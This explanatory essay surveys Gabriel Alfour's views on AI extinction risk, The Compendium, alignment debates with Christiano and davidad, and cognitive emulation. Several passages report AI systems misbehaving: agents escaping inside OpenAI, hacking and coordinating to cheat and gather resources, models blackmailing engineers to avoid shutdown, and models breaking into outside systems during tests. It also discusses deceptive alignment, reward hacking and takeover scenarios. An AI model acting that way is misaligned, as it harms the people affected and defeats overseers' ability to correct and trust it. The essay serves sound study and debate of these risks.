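# Gabriel Alfour on AI extinction risk, alignment and The Compendium

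## Who Gabriel Alfour is and what The Compendium argues

Gabriel Alfour is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who thinks advanced AI will most likely end in catastrophe unless people act to prevent it. He co-founded Conjecture, a London company that worked on AI safety, and he advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns about the same danger. He and four co-authors wrote The Compendium (2024), an online document that explains to readers who know nothing about AI why the race to build it threatens human extinction.

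Alfour's background is in theoretical computer science. Fresh out of university, he created a programming language and founded a French crypto consultancy. He had long been interested in AI, mainly because he expected it to speed up every other technology. According to the podcast interview *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (Greenberg, 2025), his worry about catastrophe grew after he used GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He read up on the subject and joined EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed online in July 2020 to build an open version of GPT-3. There he met Connor Leahy, one of its founders.

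Leahy and Sid Black, both founders of EleutherAI, started Conjecture with Alfour. A team of four was working by late 2021, and Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* dates the founding to March 2022, with Leahy as chief executive. The company raised money from technology investors including Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, and grew to at least 22 people. In 2023 it proposed cognitive emulation, a way of building AI out of understandable parts. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and left to become US director of the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's profile page *Gabriel Alfour* credits Alfour with helping Andrea Miotti found the group, and lists the subjects he explains to general audiences. The political work seems to have outlasted Conjecture, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent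 AI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual work a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such work. Alignment means getting an AI system to act according to human values. Alfour uses the word more broadly than people who mean only that a model follows its developers' intentions.

Alfour told Greenberg that his worry about extinction started from technology in general, which he says may differ a lot from how many others came to it. He likes to plot over time the blast radius of the biggest bomb that a million dollars can buy. At some point the blast covers the whole Earth, and he doubts that existing institutions could stop somebody from setting the bomb off. He means the bomb as a metaphor and says that a bioweapon would do as well. AI matters to him first because it brings that day closer, perhaps in a sudden jump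 if AI takes over AI research. Autonomous AI agents add a second danger, because they might act against people on their own. So even if AI agents were shown to stay obedient, Alfour would still fear what people might do with the technology that AI helps invent.

### The argument

The Compendium itself is a joint work. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues (the others are Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi) wanted to gather in one place arguments that had mostly appeared separately, and they promised to keep revising the text. Stripped down, their case for extinction risk runs like this:

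1. Resources hold AI back, and a lack of insight does not. Rich companies are now supplying the resources, and governments will soon join them.
2. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so nobody can say where progress must stop. The only guide is the record, in which AI overtakes people on one benchmark after another.
3. AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer can also do AI research. AGI will therefore turn quickly into superintelligence, and then into something that compares to humans as a god would.
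4. Humans could not control such systems. Malice would not be needed for extinction. Indifference would be enough, as it was when humans spread over the planet and caused the Holocene extinction of other species.

The Compendium also argues that safety research is not on track to solve the problem and that governments are ill-equipped to stop the race, so it calls for political action.

The Compendium is not quite consistent about what AGI means. Its summary first describes AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence, but later uses a lower test that is easier to apply, based on tasks done on a computer. The argument requires only the lower test.

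The document quickly found readers among people already interested in AI risk. Leahy went through it topic by topic in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a November 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write, examined it most closely. They were mostly sympathetic to the cause but still objected to a good deal of the document.

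### Resources, ideas and the missing theory

The claim that scale drives AI progress has good support. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models, reports in *AI scaling* that training with more computing power, electricity and data has consistently improved performance.

The stronger claim, that ideas are not the bottleneck, fits the evidence less well. Epoch AI also found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Something other than extra chips must have contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8. The researcher Paul Christiano, who used to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, also considers ideas very important. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he argued that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect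 their models and research secrets from theft. Those secrets would hardly be worth stealing if the industry ran on money and chips alone.

If ideas contribute on top of chips, AI progress is faster than the growth in chips would suggest, so this correction gives no reason to expect a stall. It also makes progress harder to forecast, and probably harder to police, because a government can count data centres but not ideas.

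One LessWrong reader checked a number behind the premise. The first version of The Compendium said that data centres training modern AI use up to as much electricity as 1,000 American households do in a year. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like xAI's in Memphis, draws about 150 megawatts, as much as about 121,000 households. If the sentence meant the energy for one training run, the reader still got about 3,800 households for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The authors said they would check the maths and update the text if the reader was right. They also said they had probably mixed up two sizes of GPT-2, an older model, when comparing training costs. These are careless mistakes in a document whose lay readers are expected to trust its figures, though the larger electricity figure fits the claim that resources are the bottleneck better than the original.

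Leahy and colleagues call most of the debate over whether AGI is possible pseudoscience. They are right that there is no theory of intelligence, but this proves less than they want. Without a theory, nobody can promise that AI will hit a ceiling or that the trend will continue. Their case therefore rests on the trend and some history. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a longer statement of the same case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplies the history. When people find a way to automate a computational task, computers usually end up doing it far better than any human. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence against a natural stopping point at human level. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI will improve in other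 fields, because every game of Go ends with a clear result, which most human work lacks.

"The gap" between human and artificial intelligence may also not be one thing that can shrink. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence is a single line along which machines advance. They argue that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that even within a domain it is likely to mix superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. If they are right, AI will be rather late to pass the test of doing everything a person does on a computer, because passing requires competence even at the tasks it does worst. But a system might be good enough at AI research to speed up the building of its successor while still doing badly at jobs that any office worker can do. Their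 argument is therefore a stronger objection to using AGI as a milestone than to the warning itself.

### From AI research to superintelligence

When The Compendium appeared in 2024, the idea that AI would do AI research was mostly a forecast. Part of it has since come true, at least for programming. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex became able to automate software tasks that take hours.

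Another sign is that AI has reportedly written 80% of Claude's codebase (Walsh, 2026, *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*). But lines of code are a poor measure of research. A model can write most of a program while people still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and The Compendium's argument requires AI to take over those decisions too.

The premise has held up fairly well, though writing code falls short of doing research from start to finish. Even AI that did all of the research might not improve itself quickly, because two of The Compendium's premises are hard to reconcile. If chips and electricity limit AI progress and ideas do not, a million tireless artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. A quick jump to superintelligence requires ideas to matter much more than the opening premise allows. Artificial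 researchers might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer chips. The conclusion would then hold, but The Compendium would have to give up its claim that progress depends on resources rather than insights.

The Compendium says that a system about as capable as all of humanity could pass every human scientific frontier in weeks or months. One LessWrong reader thought such a jump possible but doubted that The Compendium had justified it. This reader expected something more like smart scientists checking the work of somewhat smarter ones, who would have to show their reasoning as they went. Informed opinion has since moved some way towards The Compendium's view. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, told Patel that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This is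 only one person's estimate, but it would have sounded wild from an OpenAI board member in 2024.

### Would humans lose control, and would that kill them?

The last step relies heavily on the comparison with the Holocene extinction. One reader pointed out that this comparison supports the opposite conclusion equally well, because as people grew more capable they also came to value animals, and they now keep zoos and nature reserves and are trying to bring back the mammoth. This offers limited comfort, since conservation came after a great many extinctions and animals in reserves live there because humans allow it. But it does show that a powerless species doesn't necessarily die out. Its survival depends on what the stronger species wants, and the analogy gives no evidence about what an AI would want.

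Other writers have tried to learn more from history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence and finds that a smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and the earlier occupants cannot undo the changes. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) took precedents that people have cited, including human intelligence, corporations and the AI systems of the time, and estimated what starting probability of extinction caused by AGI by 2070 each would justify. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between roughly 0.03% and 4%. These figures justify serious concern but fall far short of making extinction likely, so anyone who thinks it is likely needs an argument specific to AI.

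The Compendium also uses a chess comparison, giving an average player (rated 1200) one-in-a-million odds against a grandmaster (rated 2500) and essentially none against the best chess program (rated 3600). Under the standard rating formula, the average player would score about one point in every 1,800 games against the grandmaster, and roughly one in a million against the program. A reader objected that chess is perfectly predictable and the world is not. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails, however clever the predictor. This limit is real, but it applies to humans too, and an AI would only need to do better than its opponents to win, not foresee everything.

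The same reader attacked the underlying principle that powerful entities control weaker ones, pointing out that a small driver steers an enormous truck, and that generals in most countries do not seize power even though they command force no civilian agency could match. Somebody replied that an American general could not simply order a coup, because subordinates would report the plan to military law enforcement. Another participant then used this reply to argue against the AI scenario. He wrote that people who talk about "the AI" launching a coup treat what might be a billion copies of a model as one agent. Those copies would have to organise, escape detection and hold on to power afterwards, which are the same problems that defeat human plotters.

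The best answer in the thread was that AIs can copy themselves. A million copies of one model share the same internals and very similar values, and a developer can change them all as a single unit, an advantage no human conspiracy has had. Events in 2026 have given this answer some support. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access, and they picked leaders. The post celebrates a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, so Yudkowsky and colleagues have reason to tell the story vividly. Cheating on tasks also falls far short of holding a country against its army. But the objection assumed that coordination would be about as hard for AIs as it is for people, and that now looks doubtful.

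The participant who raised the coordination problem suggested an alternative in which AIs might never need a coup, because they could acquire legal rights and wealth inside existing institutions, which would gradually adapt to them. Human influence would decline, "eventually quite far", but people might enhance their own minds, or keep a place in the world through law, custom and trade. Critics answered that trade protects people only while their work is worth something. Once AI labour is cheaper than any human's, they argued, AIs and their owners would want people's land but not their labour. One critic compared this to the enclosure of common land in England.

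This objection weakens The Compendium's argument, though less than it first seems to. If it is right, there is no sudden violence and extinction is only one of several possible outcomes, but humans still lose control. A slow, lawful transfer of control might also be harder to resist, because there would be no single day when everyone could see that something had gone wrong.

Indifference is the least developed part of the case as written. Current chatbots know a lot about human values and mostly act accordingly. One reader asked why an AI whose values differed only slightly from people's should do so much more harm as it grew more powerful. Another, who had read the first section and skimmed the rest, found no detailed argument for extinction apart from the comparison with a smarter species. The authors partly agreed. They replied that several people had told them the same, technical readers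 much more often than others, and that they were working on improvements. They were less receptive to a suggestion that they admit early on how crazy the claim sounds to a newcomer, because they thought such hedging would make them seem more uncertain than they were.

Bensinger and colleagues set out the missing steps more fully. They argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that with anything like present methods those goals would very likely be wrong, and that wrong goals in such a powerful system would be lethal. So the extinction argument depends on whether anyone can give a very capable AI the right goals, which examples from history and chess cannot settle.

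### How the alarm compares

When Greenberg asked whether AI would ruin everything, Alfour said that yes was the most likely answer, but that people can do a lot to avoid it. That puts him above the median even among people who work on the problem. A survey in February 2026, ahead of that year's Summit on Existential Security, asked attendees for the probability that humanity will be extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, because some gave much higher numbers. The group's median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033.

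Even one person's estimates of the risk can vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give to governments, but that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. Figures like these used to circulate mainly among specialists. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that they reached millions of people in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon published a post about resigning from Anthropic, and that many readers were shocked to learn that the field routinely discusses odds of 10% or 20%.

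The survey does not show what AI experts in general believe, because it sampled leaders and prominent thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities, most of whom had chosen their careers because they already thought the danger was large. Its question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the figure for extinction alone would be the same or lower.

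## Why he thinks alignment is unsolved, and where others disagree

Alfour thinks nobody can yet say what the right goals for a very capable AI would be. He told Greenberg in July 2025 that a system is aligned if simply following its advice would lead people to realise human values. He thinks today's AI clearly fails this test. He also thinks people sense this, since they do not let it run foreign policy or make the big decisions in their lives.

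Greenberg wondered whether such systems were misaligned or just not clever enough. Alfour doesn't separate the two. A child often acts against its own interests because it understands too little, and he would say the child is not aligned with itself.

Other researchers set a lower bar. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models pretty well aligned. He would probably even pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want. He is still very worried about future models, so he and Alfour disagree more about what "alignment" means than about the danger. Alfour's wide definition makes "alignment is unsolved" almost trivially true, since no government or company would pass his test either. A system could also fail it without threatening anybody's life.

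### A science of values

Alfour's theory of values starts with the individual. Even if someone spent a long time on introspection, wrote ten pages about what they value and gave them to a language model, he thinks they would be foolish to let the model run their life on that basis. Greenberg, who has built a test to help people identify their intrinsic values, agreed that the test was not accurate enough for that.

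Aligning AI with whole populations is harder because people's values conflict, and some depend on beings that may not exist. Alfour imagined developers testing a model on a dispute between ten atheists and ten Christians. An atheist developer and a Christian developer would mark different answers correct, and either could train the model to a perfect score and announce that it was aligned.

Even with a complete and consistent list of human values, people would not know what to do. Whether a decision is good for people often depends on events that nobody foresaw, so Alfour also wants much better prediction and a theory of how to decide well despite ignorance.

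He calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have no standard vocabulary, no objective measure of progress and no way to tell which of two methods is better. He expects a real science of alignment to be obvious when it comes, because people will also be using it to build better institutions and live better lives.

This may be more than safety requires. People have argued about the good life for thousands of years, and they could continue to do so alongside a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nobody knows how to guarantee corrigibility in a very capable system, but that is a much smaller problem than working out what humanity values.

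### Tests, constitutions and iteration

Greenberg pointed out that language models behave better than they used to. Alfour replied that developers are only fixing the failures they can see. They improve a model until it passes their limited set of evaluations. After that they can no longer tell an aligned model from a misaligned one, and they still don't know what alignment is. If a child wrote the evaluations, nobody would expect a model that passed them to be aligned with adults. An hour-long evaluation is also poor evidence of how an agent will behave over years of work or with far more power.

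Alfour doubts that enough test cases would resolve the remaining problems. He asks anyone who believes they would to forget about AI, write down the principles as a constitution, and consider whether people would trust a government, perhaps a world government, that followed this text from the first day with no chance to amend it. He thinks they obviously would not, because people cannot even write a financial regulation or design a market without unintended side effects.

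He has the same complaint about constitutional AI, the practice of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The principles will conflict, and nobody has specified the right answer when they do. Even "do no harm" is hard to apply, because stepping outside kills ants, and buying the last of something deprives somebody who may have needed it more. Doctors and judges also work with conflicting principles, but they manage because other people can review their decisions and change the rules. Alfour's objection is therefore strongest against a system that nobody can correct afterwards.

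AI companies reply that they do correct their systems, by releasing a model, watching it fail and fixing the next one. Alfour agrees that this could work. He would accept AI that grew in small steps, with agents taking on longer tasks only after they had proved safe on shorter ones. But the companies are trying to automate AI research and reach superintelligence as fast as they can, and at that point the iteration stops, because the system no longer needs human involvement. The companies may be getting close to that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

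In The Compendium, Leahy and colleagues are more pessimistic about oversight. They compare people supervising superintelligence to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. The comparison assumes that the gap in ability is already enormous when oversight begins. If the gap grows gradually, each generation of overseers faces a system only somewhat ahead of it and can use the previous generation of AI as an assistant. Unlike preschoolers reviewing Einstein's work, overseers can also set problems whose answers they know, compare copies of a model with one another and examine its internal workings. A very fast jump in ability would remove most of these advantages.

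### The exchange with Paul Christiano

Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had a detailed version of this reply. He and Alfour debated it on Slack on December 11, 2022, and the edited transcript was published as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*.

Alfour and Christiano disagreed first about whether alignment researchers can get usable feedback. Alfour said that people are bad at breaking abstract concepts into parts without a lot of measurement, and gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He thought "alignment" and "corrigibility" were far too big to study without breaking them down. He also feared that a system would change how it represents knowledge once it dealt with the real world, when it would be too late to study the change. Christiano answered that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a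 model earns a high score by cheating, in the laboratory. He put the chance that they could also study deceptive alignment there, in which a model behaves well only to serve other goals later, at above 50% if the problem emerges at all. He added that if a safety method relies on understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand the internals of today's harmless models.

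Christiano made the stronger argument here. He kept asking why nobody could deliberately produce the feared change in a weaker system, and the conversation ended before Alfour answered. Christiano admitted, though, that deceptive alignment might never appear in a laboratory.

The next dispute was over whether AI assistants can help humans judge an AI's plans. In Christiano's simple version, people sample a model's decisions and score them with an AI supervisor's help. If every plan that the model can predict people would dislike gets a low score, training favours a model that tries to produce good plans. Alfour offered a counterexample in which the supervisor can judge plans up to a day ahead, but the model then learns to plan years ahead. The humans approve a disastrous long-term plan because it looks fine to the supervisor.

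Christiano asked what would teach the planner to look years ahead without also teaching the supervisor to do so. In his scheme, the two are parts of one model trained on the same data. Training rewards one part for plans that people judge good and the other for accurate answers about what a plan would do. Alfour had pictured two separate systems, so his counterexample was much weaker against this scheme. Christiano himself acknowledged that the evaluations might not be good enough, or that the model might be deceptive. His own research was about a model that predicts a consequence of its plan but doesn't report it when people ask.

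Alfour made a stronger argument about what happens when an aligned model becomes part of a larger system. He expected the model to become entangled with its tools, its surroundings and other AIs until the whole system pursued goals nobody had chosen, perhaps without the model noticing. He compared this to people, whose goals changed as they acquired writing, markets and states. Christiano called the worry a kind of buck-passing. He argued that an aligned AI would try to align whatever it built or joined, so someone still had to explain why that would be so hard. He added that AI would speed up the solution as well as the problem, and Alfour accepted that he needed an argument for why the problem would outpace the solution.

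Even so, Christiano conceded that human feedback, adversarial training and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) do not help with this risk, and that a model combined with tools could in principle disempower everyone without representing that fact internally. Both men thought this might be their main disagreement. The agents that coordinated to cheat and gather resources inside OpenAI in 2026 make it seem less theoretical than it did in 2022.

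They also forecast the share of total investment that laboratories would put into alignment. Alfour expected 1–5% and Christiano 5–50%, depending on how bad the risks looked. The figures are hard to compare, because Alfour doubted that much of the money would buy useful work. He said funders cannot easily recognise good alignment research or tell it apart from public relations. Christiano predicted that Alfour would decide the spending was not going to real alignment. Both had a point, because spending is a poor measure of progress and a forecast that excludes work the forecaster finds unconvincing is nearly impossible to check.

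The last question was whether warning shots would slow anyone down. Christiano guessed that companies would delay by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad case. He thought politics and institutions would obstruct longer delays. According to Conjecture's summary, he expected failed coups by AI, but in the transcript he calls failed takeovers not that likely. As warnings, he was counting on laboratory demonstrations of AI overpowering a weak overseer and tests suggesting that a real takeover had some chance of success. Alfour thought people would dismiss anything that happened in a laboratory, and that a dangerous AI in the real world would wait until it could win. He later told Greenberg that companies would blame each failure on the user or the app developer, and that frequent small releases leave no single moment for alarm.

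Laboratories have since made demonstrations, including a well-known one in which AI models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers.

Real incidents followed, including four described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. In 9 of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the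 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These models did not hide until they could win, but none was attempting a takeover, so Alfour's prediction about that remains untested. He came closer than Christiano to predicting the response. The UK institute stopped routinely giving models internet access in such tests, and Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Anthropic still introduced a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. Christiano's prediction of a longer delay, however, assumed evidence that a takeover might succeed, and these incidents fall well short of that.

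Christiano has become more alarmed, and warned Patel in September 2026 that dangerous superintelligence could arrive within a year. His warning doesn't resolve their technical disputes. But if it did arrive that soon, a delay of one to two years, about the most he had thought feasible, would have to start almost immediately to be of much use.

### Have models learned what is good?

Alfour's science of values would be unnecessary if AI acquired good values on its own as it became capable. The researcher davidad, who works on tools for formal verification (mathematical proof that a system does what it should), thinks something like this has happened. In January 2026 he and Alfour argued over whether there is a "natural abstraction" of Good, a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because the world itself makes it useful. They did so in *Dialogue*, a typed conversation that they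 posted unedited on LessWrong. davidad compared Good to computing integrals, for which he would expect aliens to have mostly the same methods.

He accepts that an AI could in theory be brilliant at strategy and have no morals. But he argues that in practice the most efficient way to make a capable model is to teach it nearly all human concepts, including the concept of Good, and that the model then revises them into more coherent versions. He dates the change to somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He concedes that models still often deceive their users, which he blames partly on coding tasks that reward cheating during training and partly on hostile instructions from the companies that deploy them.

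Alfour replied that neither humans nor machines have discovered such a concept. He said that human morals work close to everyday experience but fail badly outside it, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask. If morality were like integration, he argued, whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions by now. An example came up in their exchange when davidad said that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, and Alfour answered that for many people it has some.

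davidad's best reply was that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formalised the integral. So the lack of a moral theory doesn't show that there is nothing to find. Alfour counts the long failure as evidence all the same, and it is, but it is weak evidence about what a new kind of mind could discover.

The evidence for davidad's view is weaker still. He said that existing benchmarks capture the concept badly and that he regained his confidence by talking to models. He thinks people with more than a thousand hours of such conversations can get a pretty good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour objected that spending a thousand hours with anything will reshape a person's associations and tastes, which makes them a poor judge of it. In the comments, davidad recommended learning to detect increasingly subtle deceptions and pushing back on them. Alfour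 thought this was harmful because a person who stops finding deceptions may only have reached the limit of what they can notice. Another commenter on *Dialogue* raised the simpler problem that a model may know what good means and not care about it.

Neither Alfour nor davidad changed the other's mind much. davidad expects the classic moral dilemmas to be largely dissolved by 2032, and Alfour called it irresponsible to bet humanity's future on that. davidad also thinks freezing AI at its present level would probably go badly, so continuing to develop it is now the better gamble. In a companion conversation with Vals, davidad said he finds it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone. He and Alfour both liked the idea of small experiments in coordination, such as a better way to schedule meetings, but davidad still rejected the goal of slowing AI down.

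### Whether alignment training carries over

Experiments give better evidence than long conversations with a chatbot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from committing blackmail, sabotage and similar offences in fictional dilemmas. They first trained the models on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

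The most efficient training material looked much less like the test and showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to a human facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (fragments of text) of this material reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, the same result as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail.

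Part of this result matches what Alfour says happens when developers fix visible failures. Training directly on imitation test cases improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. But he had told Greenberg not to expect results to extrapolate far beyond the few things people have tested, and in this case they extrapolated fairly far. Written principles, which he had dismissed, also worked better than examples of good behaviour alone.

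The experiments do not show that the principles were the right ones, because Anthropic wrote the constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they first learned from different documents about intended behaviour. Developers therefore have some control over which values models apply in new situations, but someone still has to choose those values.

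The good results also have limits. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Alfour's 2022 worry about changes inside models therefore has more support now than it had then, though researchers noticed this change before any catastrophe, as Christiano expected they could.

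Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated hidden, severe misalignment across its models' behaviour as very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. It acknowledged as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Alfour and METR hold similar views on what current tests can establish about stronger models.

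## Cognitive emulation: AI kept to human-like reasoning

If nobody knows how to align a very capable AI, developers could instead build one whose capabilities people can predict and limit in advance. Leahy and Alfour proposed this in *Cognitive Emulation*, a short post that Conjecture published in February 2023. They called this kind of bounded system a CoEm, short for cognitive emulation, and thought it would be far simpler to build than an aligned AGI. They claimed no credit for the ideas behind it and listed others who had proposed similar ones, including Christiano.

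### The five ideas

A cognitive emulation (CoEm) should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A program that plays brilliantly by a method nobody can explain would not be a CoEm.

Leahy and Alfour wanted to copy the logic of human thought rather than simulate neurons. A neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step, as long as the result is what human reasoning would produce and nothing unexplained happens in the background. This separates a CoEm from an uploaded brain, or "em", a word associated with the economist Robin Hanson. People might trust an upload because they trust the copying process, but the copy is as opaque as any brain, whereas they could inspect a finished CoEm.

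Leahy and Alfour's second idea was to minimize Magic, their word for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Most machine learning is Magic, and so is much human intuition. They accepted that a useful system would need some, but they wanted developers to record where it is and why it is there. They compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe memory access by default. Programmers who want to give up that protection have to mark the code with the keyword "unsafe", which doesn't make the code any safer but helps reviewers see where to look.

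This understanding should let developers predict and bound what the system can do. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. A CoEm's developers would know its abilities beforehand, so they could not move from a harmless system to a dangerous one without noticing.

Leahy and Alfour also wanted to stay within the human range because laws and institutions depend on everyone involved having human limits. As a test, they suggested that CoEms should be able to replace the humans in any arrangement that relies on humans without breaking it or changing its behaviour much. If the swap fails, the developers may only have built a "slightly fancier unaligned AGI". Leahy and Alfour thought that people have long experience of what human minds do and how badly they fail, not that humans are inherently safe.

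Finally, a CoEm should be easy to redirect. People can take on many kinds of goals, as when speedrunners put great effort into finishing a video game slightly faster, or workers do all sorts of tasks for pay. Leahy and Alfour expected to reproduce this flexibility in a CoEm without most of the emotions and desires that accompany it in people.

They planned to use such systems to end the period of acute risk. CoEms would greatly speed up research, including research on aligning superintelligence, before anyone deployed the first AGI. The plan offered no protection against a malicious or careless user.

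It also had a drawback, which they admitted in a footnote comparing the CoEm to the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue required a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that was in some sense simpler.

### What splitting a task does

To illustrate (the example is not Conjecture's), suppose a company wants to automate refunds for train tickets. It could split the job like this:

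1. A language model reads a photo of the receipt and copies out the date, route and price.
2. Ordinary code checks the price against the company's limit.
3. A language model compares the route with the employee's calendar and answers yes, no or unsure to the question of whether the trip was for work.
4. Ordinary code pays the refund if the price is within the limit and the answer is yes. Otherwise it sends the claim to a manager.

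All the Magic is in steps 1 and 3. If the code is correct, no automatic refund can exceed the limit, whatever the models output, because they don't issue the refunds. When a refund goes wrong, an auditor can also see which step failed.

But the split does not guarantee that the models' answers are correct. The first model might misread the price, the second might misunderstand the calendar, and the list might leave out a check. An employee could also claim the same ticket fifty times, because only individual payments are limited. Small errors also compound. If each step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37%.

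Refunds are an easy case because somebody can write down the steps in advance. CoEms were meant for alignment research, where that isn't possible, so the system would have to invent new steps and people would have to keep checking them. A system built from many harmless steps could also end up pursuing goals nobody chose, as Alfour feared would happen with aligned models inside larger systems.

### Objections

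Leahy and Alfour gave almost no technical detail because most other developers were racing to build AI as general and powerful as possible. One reader said the post sounded like a wish, not a research agenda. Another asked why anyone would hide a method for controlling AI. Presumably a method for building capable AI out of understandable parts would also help people who only wanted the capability. But the secrecy meant outsiders couldn't tell whether Leahy and Alfour had a good plan.

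In March 2023 three readers published *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, which took up Garrett Baker's request for an example of an experiment that would fit the agenda. A reply promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and a reader later asked whether the answers were still coming. Readers would have learned more from even one small experiment than they did from the five ideas.

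The commenter Wei Dai disputed the premise that people know how to build safe systems out of humans, arguing that companies run by humans were racing to build dangerous AI and that even AI safety organisations were taking part. Someone replied that food and medicine have become much safer since Victorian times. This is true, but Wei Dai's objection is particularly awkward for Leahy and Alfour because they argue in The Compendium that governments are ill-equipped to stop the AI race. In a footnote to the proposal, they make the weaker, more defensible claim that human minds have familiar limits and mostly do tolerable damage. But another reader pointed out that CoEms would add brainpower to the same economy without changing its incentives, so they might speed up the race.

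The chess slogan had problems too. A commenter rated about 1400 wrote that finding good moves depends mostly on an opaque intuition, which players build through practice and cannot pass on in words. AlphaZero seemed to the commenter to play much the same way. If so, a program that is good at chess for human reasons will contain a lot of Magic, and developers cannot fully imitate human thought and minimize Magic at the same time. Leahy and Alfour had already classed much intuition as Magic, but they didn't explain what to do with skills that consist mostly of intuition.

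Speed also causes problems. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, a post from April 2023, asked whether an AI that writes in seconds what takes a person hours still has human-level capability. Institutions may depend on human slowness in unplanned ways. Authoritarian governments, for example, survive partly because protesters need time to organise. Another commenter argued that one CoEm at human speed does nothing an employee couldn't do, but that a thousand running at a thousand times human speed are a completely different AI system that somebody would still have to align.

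This is probably the most damaging objection, because the plan needs CoEms to accelerate research enormously, and a CoEm slow enough to pass the swap test may be too slow to do that. Developers could instead run many copies at human speed, which would be more like founding a very large university. Institutions have some idea of how to handle universities, but one would not obviously solve alignment in time.

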